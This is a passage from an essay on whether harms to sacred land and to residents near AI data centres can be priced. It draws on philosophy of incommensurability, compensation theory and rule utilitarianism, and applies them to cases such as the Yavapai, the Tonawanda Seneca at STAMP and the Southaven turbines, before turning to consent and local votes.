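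*The Struggle for Water* (Espeland, 1998) describes three groups who kept misunderstanding one another. The bureau's older engineers believed in the dam and went on explaining its benefits. Its younger staff, who favoured formal decision analysis, wanted to score every plan fairly, including its effects on the Yavapai. They took the Yavapai's refusal to sell as a bid for a better price, when the Yavapai meant that the land wasn't for sale. One of the epigraphs to Espeland's article *Legally Mediated Identity* says "The land is our mother" and adds that you don't sell your mother. Some Yavapai felt that the bureau's decision framework misrepresented them, although its designers had meant it to account for their losses. In a review of the book, the political scientist Daniel McCool quotes Espeland's phrase for the problem, "efforts to commensurate the incommensurable".

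The Yavapai kept refusing, though the younger staff had reason to suspect that they were holding out for more money. Anyone who hopes for a higher price has a reason to say that no price is enough, and some people who say "never" eventually name a figure. In 1981 the Yavapai marched for three days to the state capitol in Phoenix, and that November the government dropped the dam. *Lessons learned from a small native American community* (Espeland, 2002) calls this a great political victory for the residents. The bureau got its water storage by enlarging two existing reservoirs instead.

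Bargaining is an even worse explanation for the Sioux tribes' refusal of payment for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States took from the Sioux in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million for the land. The tribes have never accepted the money, which has grown with interest to well over $1 billion, because they want the hills back.

### Four claims in one objection

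People who say that a place has no price are often objecting to the whole method of adding up gains and losses. Their argument goes like this:

1. Adding gains and losses requires a measure common to all of them.
2. Some local losses have no common measure with the gains from AI.
3. So any sum that covers those losses must either leave them out or misstate them.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. But the phrase "no common measure" is slippery. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". At least four of them come up in disputes over land. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre on a burial ground. An opponent might claim any of the following:

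- There is no common unit. Nobody can say how many dollars, or how many units of anything else, the burial ground and the data centre are each worth.
- Neither option is better. Keeping the burial ground isn't better than building, building isn't better than keeping it, and the two aren't equally good.
- The loss is irreplaceable. Nothing the company could provide would do for the families what the burial ground does.
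- Pricing the place misunderstands it. Someone who asks what the graves would fetch hasn't grasped what they are.

Writers disagree about what "incommensurable" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word for two options when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Other writers call such options incomparable, and use "incommensurable" for things that have no common unit of measurement.

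These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. A woman who sells her grandmother's ring to pay for her daughter's surgery knows which option is better, though nothing will replace the ring. The philosopher James Griffin thought that people often mistake this kind of loss for incomparability. Payment can also be inappropriate even when the cost is known, as when a guest offers to pay for dinner at a friend's house. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, points out that a friendship is clearly better than some bubble gum, although there is probably no unit that measures both.

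That last example limits the objection. Premise 1 holds for adding values, but we can often rank two options without adding anything. So even if a burial ground and a data centre cannot be measured in a common unit, one might still be the better choice.

### When neither option is better

Suppose the data centre would bring $500 million in benefits, and after careful thought we can't say that it is better or worse than keeping the burial ground. Perhaps the two are exactly equal. Philosophers test this by making one option slightly better. Add $1 million to the data centre's benefits. The improved data centre is certainly better than the original, so if the original were exactly as good as the burial ground, the improved one would have to be better than the burial ground:

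if A⁺ > A and A = B, then A⁺ > B

But hardly anyone who was torn between building and keeping the burial ground at $500 million would find that $501 million settled the choice. If the extra million doesn't make building better, the two options weren't equal to begin with. Joseph Raz made this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) about a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

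One reply is that one option really is better, or the two are equal, and we can't tell which. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that such ignorance can't explain every case. You might find that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. Nobody is better placed than you to know what you like. Ignorance is more plausible with a burial ground, which isn't a matter of taste, but Chang has a more general argument that applies there too. Suppose the two options were exactly equal when the data centre's benefits came to $512,340,118. Then fifty cents more would make building better, and fifty cents less would make it worse. It is hard to believe that a difference of one dollar could decide whether to dig up the graves.

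It is also hard to believe that a single hair decides whether a man is bald, but only because "bald" is vague. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. A data centre worth $1,000 is clearly worse than keeping the burial ground, and one that would save a million lives is clearly better. Between them is a range in which it is neither true nor false that building is better. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. His argument assumes that if we can rule out that B is better than A, but can't rule out that A is better than B, then A is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports many counterexamples to this principle, so it is safer to say only that vagueness may explain some apparent cases of incomparability.

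Chang has a different explanation. She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. It would be odd if a tiny improvement in one respect made comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that besides being better, worse or equal, two things can be "on a par". We could make the same argument about data centres by starting with one that produces only a few cartoons and improving it a little at a time. Critics suspect that this is the puzzle about baldness again. Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness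 by stipulating an answer, but that a stipulation wouldn't resolve a hard choice between two careers.

It may not matter much to someone deciding on a permit whether the explanation is incomparability, vagueness or parity. In each case, there is a range of benefits in which another million dollars doesn't change the answer. An analyst who reports a net benefit of $3.2 million in that range is claiming precision that doesn't exist. Outside the range, the comparison may be quite easy.

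Incomparability can also support building the data centre. If neither option is better, then building isn't worse than keeping the burial ground. On one common view of rational choice, which the economist Amartya Sen defended, it is enough to pick an option that isn't worse than any other. The company could then justifiably build, at least as far as outcomes are concerned.

Incomparability can also let a community lose land for nothing. Suppose we can't rank 100 acres of old woodland against a $20 million fund, or the same fund against 60 acres of similar woodland. A county board trades the 100 acres for the fund, and some years later a new board spends the fund on the 60 acres. Each exchange looks permissible, but together they leave the county with 40 fewer acres and nothing in return. Broome answers that someone who chose the fund over 100 acres has in effect already chosen it over 60,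 and shouldn't reverse that choice without admitting it was a mistake. One person might stay consistent in this way, but a board whose members change at every election could easily forget the earlier choice.

### Refusing to name a price

Raz made a different argument about money, closer to what the Yavapai said. Most people would be indignant if somebody offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this indignation expresses a belief that companionship and money can't be compared. He also thought that people who lack this belief aren't capable of that kind of companionship, but that they have chosen a different sort of life rather than made a mistake.

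He also noticed that the objection is to direct exchanges. Many people take a better-paid job in another city, even though they will see less of their friends, and feel no shame about it. Similarly, many workers accept higher pay for a job that exposes them to a carcinogen but wouldn't accept a lump sum for the exposure alone. This is a problem for any estimate of the value of a statistical life based on the extra pay in dangerous jobs. A worker who accepts that pay is choosing a whole job, with its colleagues, skills and hours, so the same worker might not give up clean air at home for the same amount.

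Chang accepts that friends should refuse to sell each other but doubts that incomparability is the reason. Thinking your friendship is worth more than a dollar hardly disqualifies you as a friend. And if friendship were incomparable with money, money would be just as incomparable with friendship, so believing this couldn't express any special respect for the friend. She suggests that people mean something stronger, that friendship is "emphatically better" than money. A good is emphatically better than a sum of money when it would still be better however much money we added.

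The idea that land can be emphatically better than money fits what the Yavapai said better than incomparability does. They thought that selling their land would be wrong, whereas incomparability would make keeping it and selling it both reasonable, with neither the better choice. It also protects a place in a way that incomparability can't, since it makes selling the worse option at any price. But Chang notes that being emphatically better applies to particular things and not to whole categories. She would give up a dull acquaintance with the local butcher for a million dollars, although friendship is a higher kind of good than money. Similarly, moving a cemetery's fence back by a foot, where there are no graves, might be a fair exchange for a new clinic. A claim that land is sacred therefore has to be about that particular land and what would happen to it.

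Elizabeth Anderson makes the best-known version of the complaint about pricing. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, a chapter of *Value in Ethics and Economics*, Anderson (1993) argues that human life and the environment aren't mere commodities, and that an analysis which values them only as commodities ignores their proper place in public life. More broadly, she thinks things differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. Using a tool, admiring a painting and loving a parent are different ways of valuing, not different amounts of one attitude. In a later essay, she imagines someone who can save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks this person should ask what a child owes a mother and what friends owe each other, rather than which of the two is worth more.

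Chang replies that Anderson has shown only that we shouldn't compare such things with a common unit or treat them as quantities to maximise. We can still judge that one option is better, perhaps because it does more to fulfil our duties. I think Chang is right, but Anderson's criticism of cost-benefit analysis still largely applies, because that method uses a common unit to find the option with the largest total.

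### The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and STAMP

A dispute in western New York involves several of these claims. The Genesee County Economic Development Center is building the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a 1,250-acre industrial site, on Seneca ancestral land next to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation. According to Central Current's *What Haudenosaunee resistance to reindustrialization means for ancestral lands*, the Nation has resisted industry there since 2005, long before anyone needed land for AI.

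In July 2025 the Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over the agency's approval of $472 million in subsidies for a data centre proposed by Stream US Data Centers. The suit accused the agency of breaking the state's environmental review law, according to Allies of Tonawanda Seneca Nation's *Tonawanda Seneca Nation, Sierra Club sue to stop massive data center* (2025). By December Stream had submitted a new plan for a 2.2-million-square-foot complex that would draw 500 megawatts, according to NY Renews' campaign page *Tell NYSDEC to take lead agency status for Project Double Reed*. NY Renews' *Public comments on STREAM US Data Centers STAMP data center complex* reports that the subsidy request had grown to $1.46 billion by April 2026.

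In July 2026, on the eve of a statewide moratorium on data centres, the hydrogen company Plug Power announced that it was selling land at STAMP to Stream for $142 million. Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*, reports that the sale has a final deadline in March. Ironcloud (2026), in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, argues that the moratorium gives an appearance of accountability without the structural change that real accountability would require. On 11 November 2026 the Nation's supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to stop the project permanently.

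Christine Abrams, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's administrator, told Central Current, "We're fighting for our way of life." Earthjustice's *Stopping a Proposed Manufacturing Megasite Near the Tonawanda Seneca Nation’s Land* explains that people hunt, fish and gather traditional medicines in the nearby Big Woods, and have passed down knowledge of those medicines for centuries. Earthjustice's *Tonawanda Seneca Nation Files Lawsuit Challenging Industrial Sewage Pipeline*, about a wastewater pipe for the park, quotes Chief Roger Hill, who calls the industrialisation of the site "not just an environmental concern but a matter of human rights". He says that noise, light and trucks are driving wildlife away.

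The Nation also objects to how officials have treated it. It asked the New York Power Authority to notify it directly when projects at STAMP apply for cheap hydropower, according to the Yonkers Times. Its supporters appeal to the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua. Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026) quotes the treaty as protecting the "free use and enjoyment" of the lands of the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy of six nations that includes the Tonawanda Seneca. Rochester city council members Lupien and Martin (2026) wrote that the project "continues a pattern of decisions made without respecting Indigenous sovereignty".

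The Nation's complaint about sovereignty would stand even if someone could price the Big Woods perfectly. If a stranger takes your car and leaves a cheque for twice its value, you have still lost the right to decide whether to sell it.

The complaint about the Big Woods is partly a question of fact. The data centre wouldn't replace the woods, and its effect on them depends on how far the noise carries, where the water drains and whether the deer come back. Biologists and engineers can study all this without pricing anything, and if the effects turned out to be slight, this part of the loss would be slight too. But if hunting and gathering became impossible, people would have no way to teach their children how to use the woods. Valuing the deer as venison and the plants as similar pharmacy remedies would therefore leave out most of what the Nation had lost.

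### What a payment can restore

In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation. The first gives people new means to the ends they already had, and the second offers them different ends that they might find just as satisfying. If a data centre's pumping dries up a farmer's well, a deeper well lets the farmer keep farming. If the company instead buys the farm and pays for a comfortable retirement in Florida, the farmer may be just as happy, but will have a different life. Goodin's example of the second kind was sending a bereaved person on a Mediterranean cruise.

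Economists' measures of compensation don't distinguish between money that helps people pursue the same ends as before and money that offers them different ones. Willingness to accept is a single sum, whether the money would go on a new well or a beach house. Goodin thought the distinction mattered because people want to succeed at the particular things they have built their lives around, not just to get as much satisfaction as possible from whatever is available. If he is right, a company that can offer only different ends has a stronger reason to avoid the harm.

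It is often hard to decide what somebody's ends are. A house ten miles away will serve a resident who wants to live somewhere quiet, but no other house will serve one who wants to live where her grandparents lived. A company will tend to describe people's ends broadly, so that substitutes are easy to find, and an opponent can describe them so narrowly that every loss is irreplaceable, even the loss of a view. People's behavior before the dispute can help settle the question. Someone who has moved house every three years probably wasn't attached to one street, but a community that has gathered medicines in the same woods for centuries probably was attached to those woods.

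American law similarly requires people who ask for a preliminary injunction to show that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later wouldn't adequately remedy. In its request to stop the Southaven turbines, the NAACP quotes the Supreme Court's remark that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages".

The residents in the brief have lost fairly ordinary things. Stephanie Norvell and her husband, both cancer survivors with heart conditions, live less than a mile from the plant, and she worries about what the air will do to them when she gardens or has guests on the deck. Tracy Thornton used to relax in his renovated garage with the door open to the breeze and now keeps it shut. Khadijah Sheard, a nurse, moved away. Damages could buy Thornton an air-conditioned den, but in Goodin's terms this would be only a partial substitute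 if he wanted to sit in the fresh air at home.

The law recognises that some losses are irreplaceable, but courts can still weigh them against money. In *Amoco v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the case that the NAACP quotes, Alaska Native villages wanted to stop oil exploration that they feared would damage their hunting and fishing. The Supreme Court ruled against them. It thought that such damage was unlikely, and it weighed the possible harm against about $70 million that the oil companies had committed and would have lost.

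### Do people's own choices settle it?

Defenders of adding up gains and losses can point out that people often trade away precious things. At Fort McDowell, 57 people voted to sell. Chicago moved more than a thousand graves to make room for a runway at O'Hare. Families sell farms they have worked for generations, sometimes because a data-centre developer has made a very good offer.

These choices are good evidence against the claim that such things are always incomparable, since people often make them for reasons and believe they have chosen well. They are weaker evidence that such things can be measured in a common unit. When a family sells its farm for $5 million, the sale shows that it preferred the money in its circumstances, which might include a large debt, but not that the farm was worth $5 million to the family or that the neighbours would sell theirs for the same amount. The 57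 votes also don't show that the other 144 people were wrong. If the money had gone to everyone, those who wanted to sell would have got what they wanted, and the rest would have got cash in place of a home.

A utilitarian might use well-being instead of money as the common measure, so that the loss of Fort McDowell and a water shortage in Phoenix both matter because of their effects on people's lives. Whether this works depends on which account of well-being is right. If well-being is pleasure, there may be a unit in principle, though nobody knows how to measure it accurately. If it is a list of separate goods, there is again no common unit, because we would need to know how much friendship makes up for a given loss of health. Measuring well-being would also leave out part of what the objectors say is at stake. Chief Hill speaks of a responsibility to protect the land and future generations,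 and a utilitarian can count the well-being of those generations but not the responsibility itself.

Even if well-being provided a common unit for comparing losses and benefits, using it might not protect the place. Fort McDowell had a few hundred residents, and well over a million people lived in and around Phoenix, so the total benefit of slightly greener lawns could outweigh the grief of every Yavapai on the reservation. Someone who objects to that result needs to argue that small benefits to many people cannot always be added up to outweigh severe losses to a few, as well as questioning how the losses are measured.

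The strongest reply to opponents of data centres is that AI's benefits are hard to price too. Scientific understanding has no market price, and $13 million doesn't measure what a parent gains when a new drug saves their child. If estimates of the Nation's losses are unreliable because the losses have no unit, so are estimates of everyone else's gains, and the true gains might be much larger than estimated. We may also feel quite sure which loss is worse when lives are at stake; most people, for example, would let a burial ground flood if that were the only way to save a town.

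But only the extra benefit of building at STAMP rather than elsewhere counts, and that is much easier to price. If Stream built in Ohio instead, it might lose some cheap power, part of a subsidy and perhaps a year, which an analyst can roughly convert into money. So the comparison is between harm to a place that people regard as irreplaceable and the extra cost of building elsewhere, unless no other site is suitable or the delay would itself cause deaths.

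### Asthma, lost sleep and the loss of a place

The claim that there is no common unit holds up best against these replies, at least when the unit is money and the loss is a place like Fort McDowell. The claim that the loss is irreplaceable also holds up. Treating such a place as something for sale is a mistake, but one can still judge that a particular threat to human life matters more. The claim that neither option is better may be true in some cases, but it gives people who want to save the place no reason to prefer their own side.

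Most of the harm from data centres can be compared, at least roughly, with other harms and benefits. Health economists compare illnesses using quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as one and a year with severe asthma counts as less. The scale is rough, and people with disabilities have criticised it for undervaluing their lives, but it lets analysts compare an asthma attack with a benefit to someone else's health. People also take small risks with their lungs for ordinary reasons, such as living near a good job. Medicine and air filters can make up for some of the harm from pollution, and catalysts can prevent much of it. Lost lives and permanently damaged lungs cannot be replaced, but we can still say that thirty deaths are worse than three.

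Noise is usually even easier to make good, because engineers can measure it and quieter fans or better windows may fully restore a resident's sleep. It is harder when residents can't leave their home without losing much else. Khadijah Sheard moved away from the turbines, but her church is still in Southaven, and she worries about the air when she goes there.

A single objection can include both kinds of loss. In October 2026 the council of the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe formally opposed very large data centres on or near its territory at Akwesasne, on New York's border with Canada. *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* (Rickert, 2026) lists the council's concerns as health, water, air quality, energy use and cultural resources. A developer could largely address the first four with dry cooling, catalysts and clean power, but these measures would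 not protect cultural resources.

Opponents can also weaken their own claims for compensation by calling every harm priceless. A neighbour who sues for damages over a constant hum is asking a court to put a figure on lost sleep, and if no figure could be right, the company would have a good argument for paying nothing.

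## Fixed limits, consent and local votes

An official deciding about a place like the Big Woods may never get a single figure for what people would lose, but a rough range is sometimes enough. In 1970 Amartya Sen illustrated this with the story of Nero playing music while Rome burned. We have no exact scale for comparing Nero's delight with everyone else's suffering, but by any sensible comparison the fire left Romans worse off in total. Sen called this kind of ranking a partial ordering because it settles some comparisons and leaves others open.

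### Deciding with a range

Suppose reasonable people value the loss of an old wood at anything from $20 million to $300 million. Three projects would each destroy it, and an analyst has worked out what each would gain after all its other costs:

| Gain before counting the wood | Net result if the wood is worth $20m | Net result if it is worth $300m | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | −$10m | −$290m | Fails on every valuation |
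| $100m | +$80m | −$200m | Undecided |
| $400m | +$380m | +$100m | Passes on every valuation |

The exact value of the wood matters only for the $100 million project. But even the $400 million project should be compared with its alternatives, such as moving the building to spare the wood.

Some people will say that no sum is high enough. If the range has no upper end, it will always include a valuation higher than a project's gain, so no project that destroys the wood clearly passes. But the $10 million project still clearly fails. The result therefore depends heavily on who sets the ends of the range, and a developer will want it to start at zero.

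Sen's answer in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) was public reasoning, in which people with different interests scrutinise one another's judgements. This would probably rule out the valuations of a developer who counts only the timber and of someone who would let a town drown to save the trees. New facts can narrow the range of valuations further. If a noise study showed that the deer would stay, some of the highest valuations would be hard to defend.

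If the $100 million project is still undecided after all this, officials need another basis for a decision, such as a limit they set in advance or the consent of the people affected.

### Limits as rights

One argument for fixed limits is that people have rights. Nozick described rights as "side constraints", which restrict how we may pursue a goal and aren't weighed against it. If residents have a right not to suffer serious harm from a company's turbines, the usefulness of the company's chatbot doesn't justify violating that right.

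A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid driving and cooking, so a workable right needs a threshold. For hazardous pollutants such as benzene, the EPA has since 1989 normally accepted a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. Cork's figures for Southaven's permanent plant imply a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 over thirty years for the most exposed residents. The EPA doesn't apply its benzene benchmark to PM2.5, but anyone who thinks the benchmark protects a right needs to explain why it shouldn't also apply to deaths from particles.

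Legal rights often don't specify how much environmental harm is too much. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls for a high level of environmental protection, but Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that this doesn't make every increase in energy or water use unlawful.

American air-quality standards come closer to fixed limits. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these standards. But companies may treat such a limit as permission to pollute up to it. A plant that meets the PM2.5 standard may still do harm that cheap controls would prevent. A limit therefore works best alongside a comparison of the options that meet it.

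### Why a utilitarian might want rules

Utilitarians can also defend fixed limits by arguing that people who follow them usually do more good than people who judge each case for themselves. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of astronomical tables that saves sailors from working out the positions of the stars at sea. He also argued that society should protect certain interests as rights, above all security, because everyone is better off when it does.

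R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by imagining an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could safely judge every case on its merits. People lack the archangel's abilities and are especially bad at judging cases in which they stand to gain. Hare thought we should choose good general principles when we have time to reflect, and then mostly stick to them. An executive with thousands of idle chips has an interest in running them, and so is not well placed to decide whether the neighbours can do without catalysts.

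In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin argues that even utilitarian officials will mostly have to work through general, public rules, because they make policy for large populations whose members they know only on average. People also plan their lives around such rules. For example, a family may buy a house assuming that nobody can build a power plant nearby without a permit.

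Brad Hooker argues in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. Rules that let companies pollute whenever they believed it served the greater good would do badly by this standard, because companies would believe it too often.

For example, suppose 100 companies ask to run turbines without controls. In five cases an exception would do $50 million more good than harm, and in the other 95 it would do $10 million more harm than good. A perfect regulator would approve only the five good requests, for a net gain of $250 million. A regulator who also approved 30 of the bad ones would cause a net loss of $50 million. Refusing all 100 requests would be better than that, even though five of them were good.

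In this example, considering exceptions is worthwhile only if the regulator wrongly approves fewer than 25 of the 95 bad requests. So the utilitarian case for a strict limit depends on how often officials make mistakes and how much benefit the justified exceptions would bring. If one of the good requests would save thousands of lives, even a fairly careless regulator might do more good than a strict rule.

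J. J. C. Smart objected that a utilitarian who keeps a rule when breaking it would do more good is guilty of "rule worship". Hare's followers can reply that people rarely know when breaking a rule would do more good, and that a company's confidence is weak evidence that it would. If a regulator were infallible, a utilitarian would have little reason to keep the limit, except that exceptions might frighten people. Someone who believes in rights would still object, because the resident's claim does not depend on regulators making mistakes.

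### Whether Congress has already decided

In the Southaven case, the NAACP's lawyers make a legal version of the argument for rules. They write that where Congress has forbidden something, "it has balanced the equities already", so a judge shouldn't weigh them again for each polluter. The permit they say xAI needed would require the largest cut in pollution that is achievable after regulators consider energy, environmental and economic costs. They object that xAI avoided this process, which should have taken place before construction. They argue that exempting turbines because a developer promises they are temporary would replace the process with the developer's word.

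Congress wrote the Clean Air Act long before anyone needed hundreds of megawatts for AI, and could not have weighed what Grok does for the military. That is a good reason for Congress to reconsider the law, but a weaker reason for a company to act as if Congress had already changed it, because the company would benefit from wrongly assuming that Congress would agree.

The NAACP's argument also has legal limits. The group concedes in its brief that courts need not order a halt in every case, and the Supreme Court said much the same in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barceló* (1982). Navy pilots training near Puerto Rico had been dropping bombs into the sea without the required water pollution permit. A judge ordered the Navy to apply for one but let the training continue in the meantime, and the Supreme Court held that the judge had the power to do so. But the judge had found no appreciable harm to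 the environment, which is an important difference from Southaven.

### Who may declare an emergency

A limit with no exceptions would sometimes have monstrous results. If shutting down a power plant would leave hospitals without electricity, hardly anyone would insist on closing it over a missing permit. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a catastrophe, and Hooker's ideal code includes a rule about preventing disasters. But a limit protects nobody if the person who wants the exception can also declare the emergency.

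The Clean Air Act already contains several emergency exceptions, and none lets the polluter decide. The president can exempt a polluting source owned by the executive branch, for up to a year at a time, if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest", and must report the exemptions to Congress. In an energy emergency, a governor can suspend parts of a state's air-quality plan for up to four months, but must first offer a public hearing, and the president must agree that the emergency exists. Neither exception clearly fits a private company that wants to run a data centre sooner.

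The Justice Department also may not end the Southaven suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Still, the executive branch knows things about a war that a judge doesn't. A sensible rule would let it present that evidence, in secret if necessary, to someone who can refuse the exemption, and would give any exemption an end date.

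### Asking the people who live there

Even when a power plant stays within the limits, someone has to decide which community will host it. In *Environmental Justice* (2002), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that people are entitled to equal protection from environmental risks unless there is a good reason to treat them differently, and that those who want to impose the unequal risk must supply the reason. This doesn't require everyone to live with the same air pollution, since a plant has to go somewhere. But cheap land may not be a good enough reason if the land is cheap because of the factories already there.

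Criteria that seem neutral can lead to unequal treatment, as one of Shrader-Frechette's examples shows. In the 1990s Louisiana Energy Services proposed a uranium enrichment plant between two Black communities near the town of Homer. It started with 78 possible sites, where on average about 28% of the people living within a mile were Black. That share rose each time the company narrowed its list, reaching 97% at the chosen site. In 1997 a federal licensing board refused the licence, partly because the regulator's staff hadn't properly investigated whether race had influenced the choice.

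Shrader-Frechette also thinks the people at risk should give informed consent, as patients do before surgery. They must know about the risk, understand it and be free to refuse. Zakiya Mabery never had the chance to consent. According to ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026), Mabery bought a home in Augusta, Georgia, and later learned that officials had approved a $2 billion data centre ten minutes' walk away without holding a public hearing.

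ABC News also reports figures from a Harvard tool called Zoned Out. Communities that got a hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, while those that didn't were about 60% people of colour. Communities blocked 66% of the projects that had a hearing, while 80% of those without one were approved. Hearings probably don't explain all of that difference, because projects on land already zoned for industry often need no hearing and are easier to approve anyway, and officials may be more likely to hold hearings where people are already angry. But if industrial zoning removes the hearing, people who already live near factories lose a chance to object to more development.

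A tribal nation's right to govern itself is another reason to require its consent. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says that states should consult indigenous peoples to obtain their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. The declaration isn't legally binding, and governments disagree about whether it gives indigenous peoples a veto. Without something close to a veto, though, officials could consult the Tonawanda Seneca Nation and then go ahead with a project over its objections.

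A town's consent is harder to define, because its residents disagree. If 60% vote for a data centre, the other 40% haven't consented to breathe its exhaust. Requiring every resident's agreement would give each of them a veto, and somebody would nearly always use it. A local vote is a compromise that gives residents some control over the decision, though any of them can still be outvoted.

### What voters and governments have decided

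On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data centre measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters chose the more restrictive side in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

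In Bonatesta's list, voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month pauses. Nine of the 41 measures weren't binding. Grove City, Ohio, didn't ban data centres but will require a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) gives a slightly different count of 42 questions in eight states, all of which went against data centres. Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60% to 88%. In Ohio, it was about 80% in Trenton, which voted heavily for Trump in 2024, and 82% in Granville, which favoured Kamala Harris. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

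These results are strong evidence that most voters in those towns didn't want data centres on the terms available. They are weaker evidence about how much harm the voters expected, since someone who dislikes AI and someone who fears for a child's lungs cast the same vote. A yes-or-no question can also hide a willingness to compromise. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, had 15 people act as residents preparing for a town meeting about a data centre. Some made recommendations conditional on safeguards such as disclosure of water use. The exercise was very small and no real homes were at stake, but a ballot that offered conditions might well get different answers.

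Many governments have paused construction without a public vote. On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul halted permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) explains that the halt can last up to a year while the state writes rules to protect residents, the environment and the grid. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues report that in North Carolina, Raleigh's council voted 7–1 in October for a six-month pause, and Charlotte's pause could last until October 2027. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState, while South Dakota passed a law letting local governments regulate or ban data centres.

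Macdonald argues that halting construction is justified only if the harm is large compared with the world's total environmental damage, if narrower rules can't prevent it, or if it won't fade as technology improves. The point about narrower rules is the most persuasive, because a town worried about water can require dry cooling instead of banning the building. But writing such rules takes time, and a permit usually gives a developer rights under the rules in force when it is issued. When Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for 180 days in March 2026, two projects already in the permit process stayed under the old rules, according to Miklian. A pause can therefore give a council time to write narrower rules before more projects get permits. That defence is weaker if the council keeps renewing the pause without writing the rules.

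A court can also require better information without banning a project. Google had permission to build a data centre in Cerrillos, in the Chilean capital Santiago, where residents worried about the water it would take during a long drought. Marciniak reports that in 2024 Chile's Second Environmental Court required the project's assessment to include the effects of climate change. The court could object that the assessment had left out something important without deciding how much AI is worth. Later that year Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design, which would use less water.

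### When a few can block what helps many

The most common objection to local consent is that it lets a few people stop projects that would benefit millions. A town might refuse even the $400 million project that passes on every reasonable valuation of the wood. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that local opposition stalled, blocked or led to the withdrawal of $137–172 billion in announced projects between January 2024 and May 2026. That figure overstates what the public has lost, because it measures planned investment and includes delayed projects that companies may still build. But it is large enough that the objection deserves an answer.

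How much a local veto matters depends on how many communities have to agree. Suppose a company is considering 20 towns for a data centre and needs only one to accept. If each town has a 10% chance of accepting and the towns decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is about 88%. A power line that crosses 20 towns needs all of them to accept. Even if each has a 90% chance of accepting, the chance that they all do is only about 12%. So a utilitarian who wants clean power for data centres has much more reason to worry about vetoes over power lines than over the data centres themselves.

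Towns copy one another, and the November results suggest that many would now refuse almost any offer. If every town refuses, the vetoes amount to a national ban that no national body has debated. Finland's experience with nuclear waste is more encouraging. Finnish law lets a municipality veto a waste repository, but in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20–7 to accept one. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, which brought jobs and made the industry familiar, so other towns might not have agreed as readily.

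In some cases, a town still shouldn't have the final word. If a hospital's computing had to be at one site and patients would die without it, a state could reasonably overrule the town. But the state should have to show that no other site would do, which is much harder when a company has already considered several.

### When the majority outvotes the most exposed

Local votes can also fail the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a data centre would save 9,700 of a town's residents $100 each in tax, and cost the 300 who live beside it $10,000 each in lost sleep and lower house prices. If everyone votes for their own interests, the project wins with 97% of the vote. It would fail a cost-benefit analysis, because the losses come to $3 million and the gains to $970,000. Here a vote protects the neighbours even less than a cost-benefit analysis does, because it doesn't measure how much each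 person stands to lose.

People downwind in the next county don't get a vote. Those who attend hearings are often homeowners with free time, as Miklian notes, citing earlier research on land-use decisions. A tenant on night shifts may be just as exposed to the noise but much less likely to speak. So a town's approval can't replace limits on noise and pollution, and the 300 neighbours need a right that the other 9,700 residents can't vote away.

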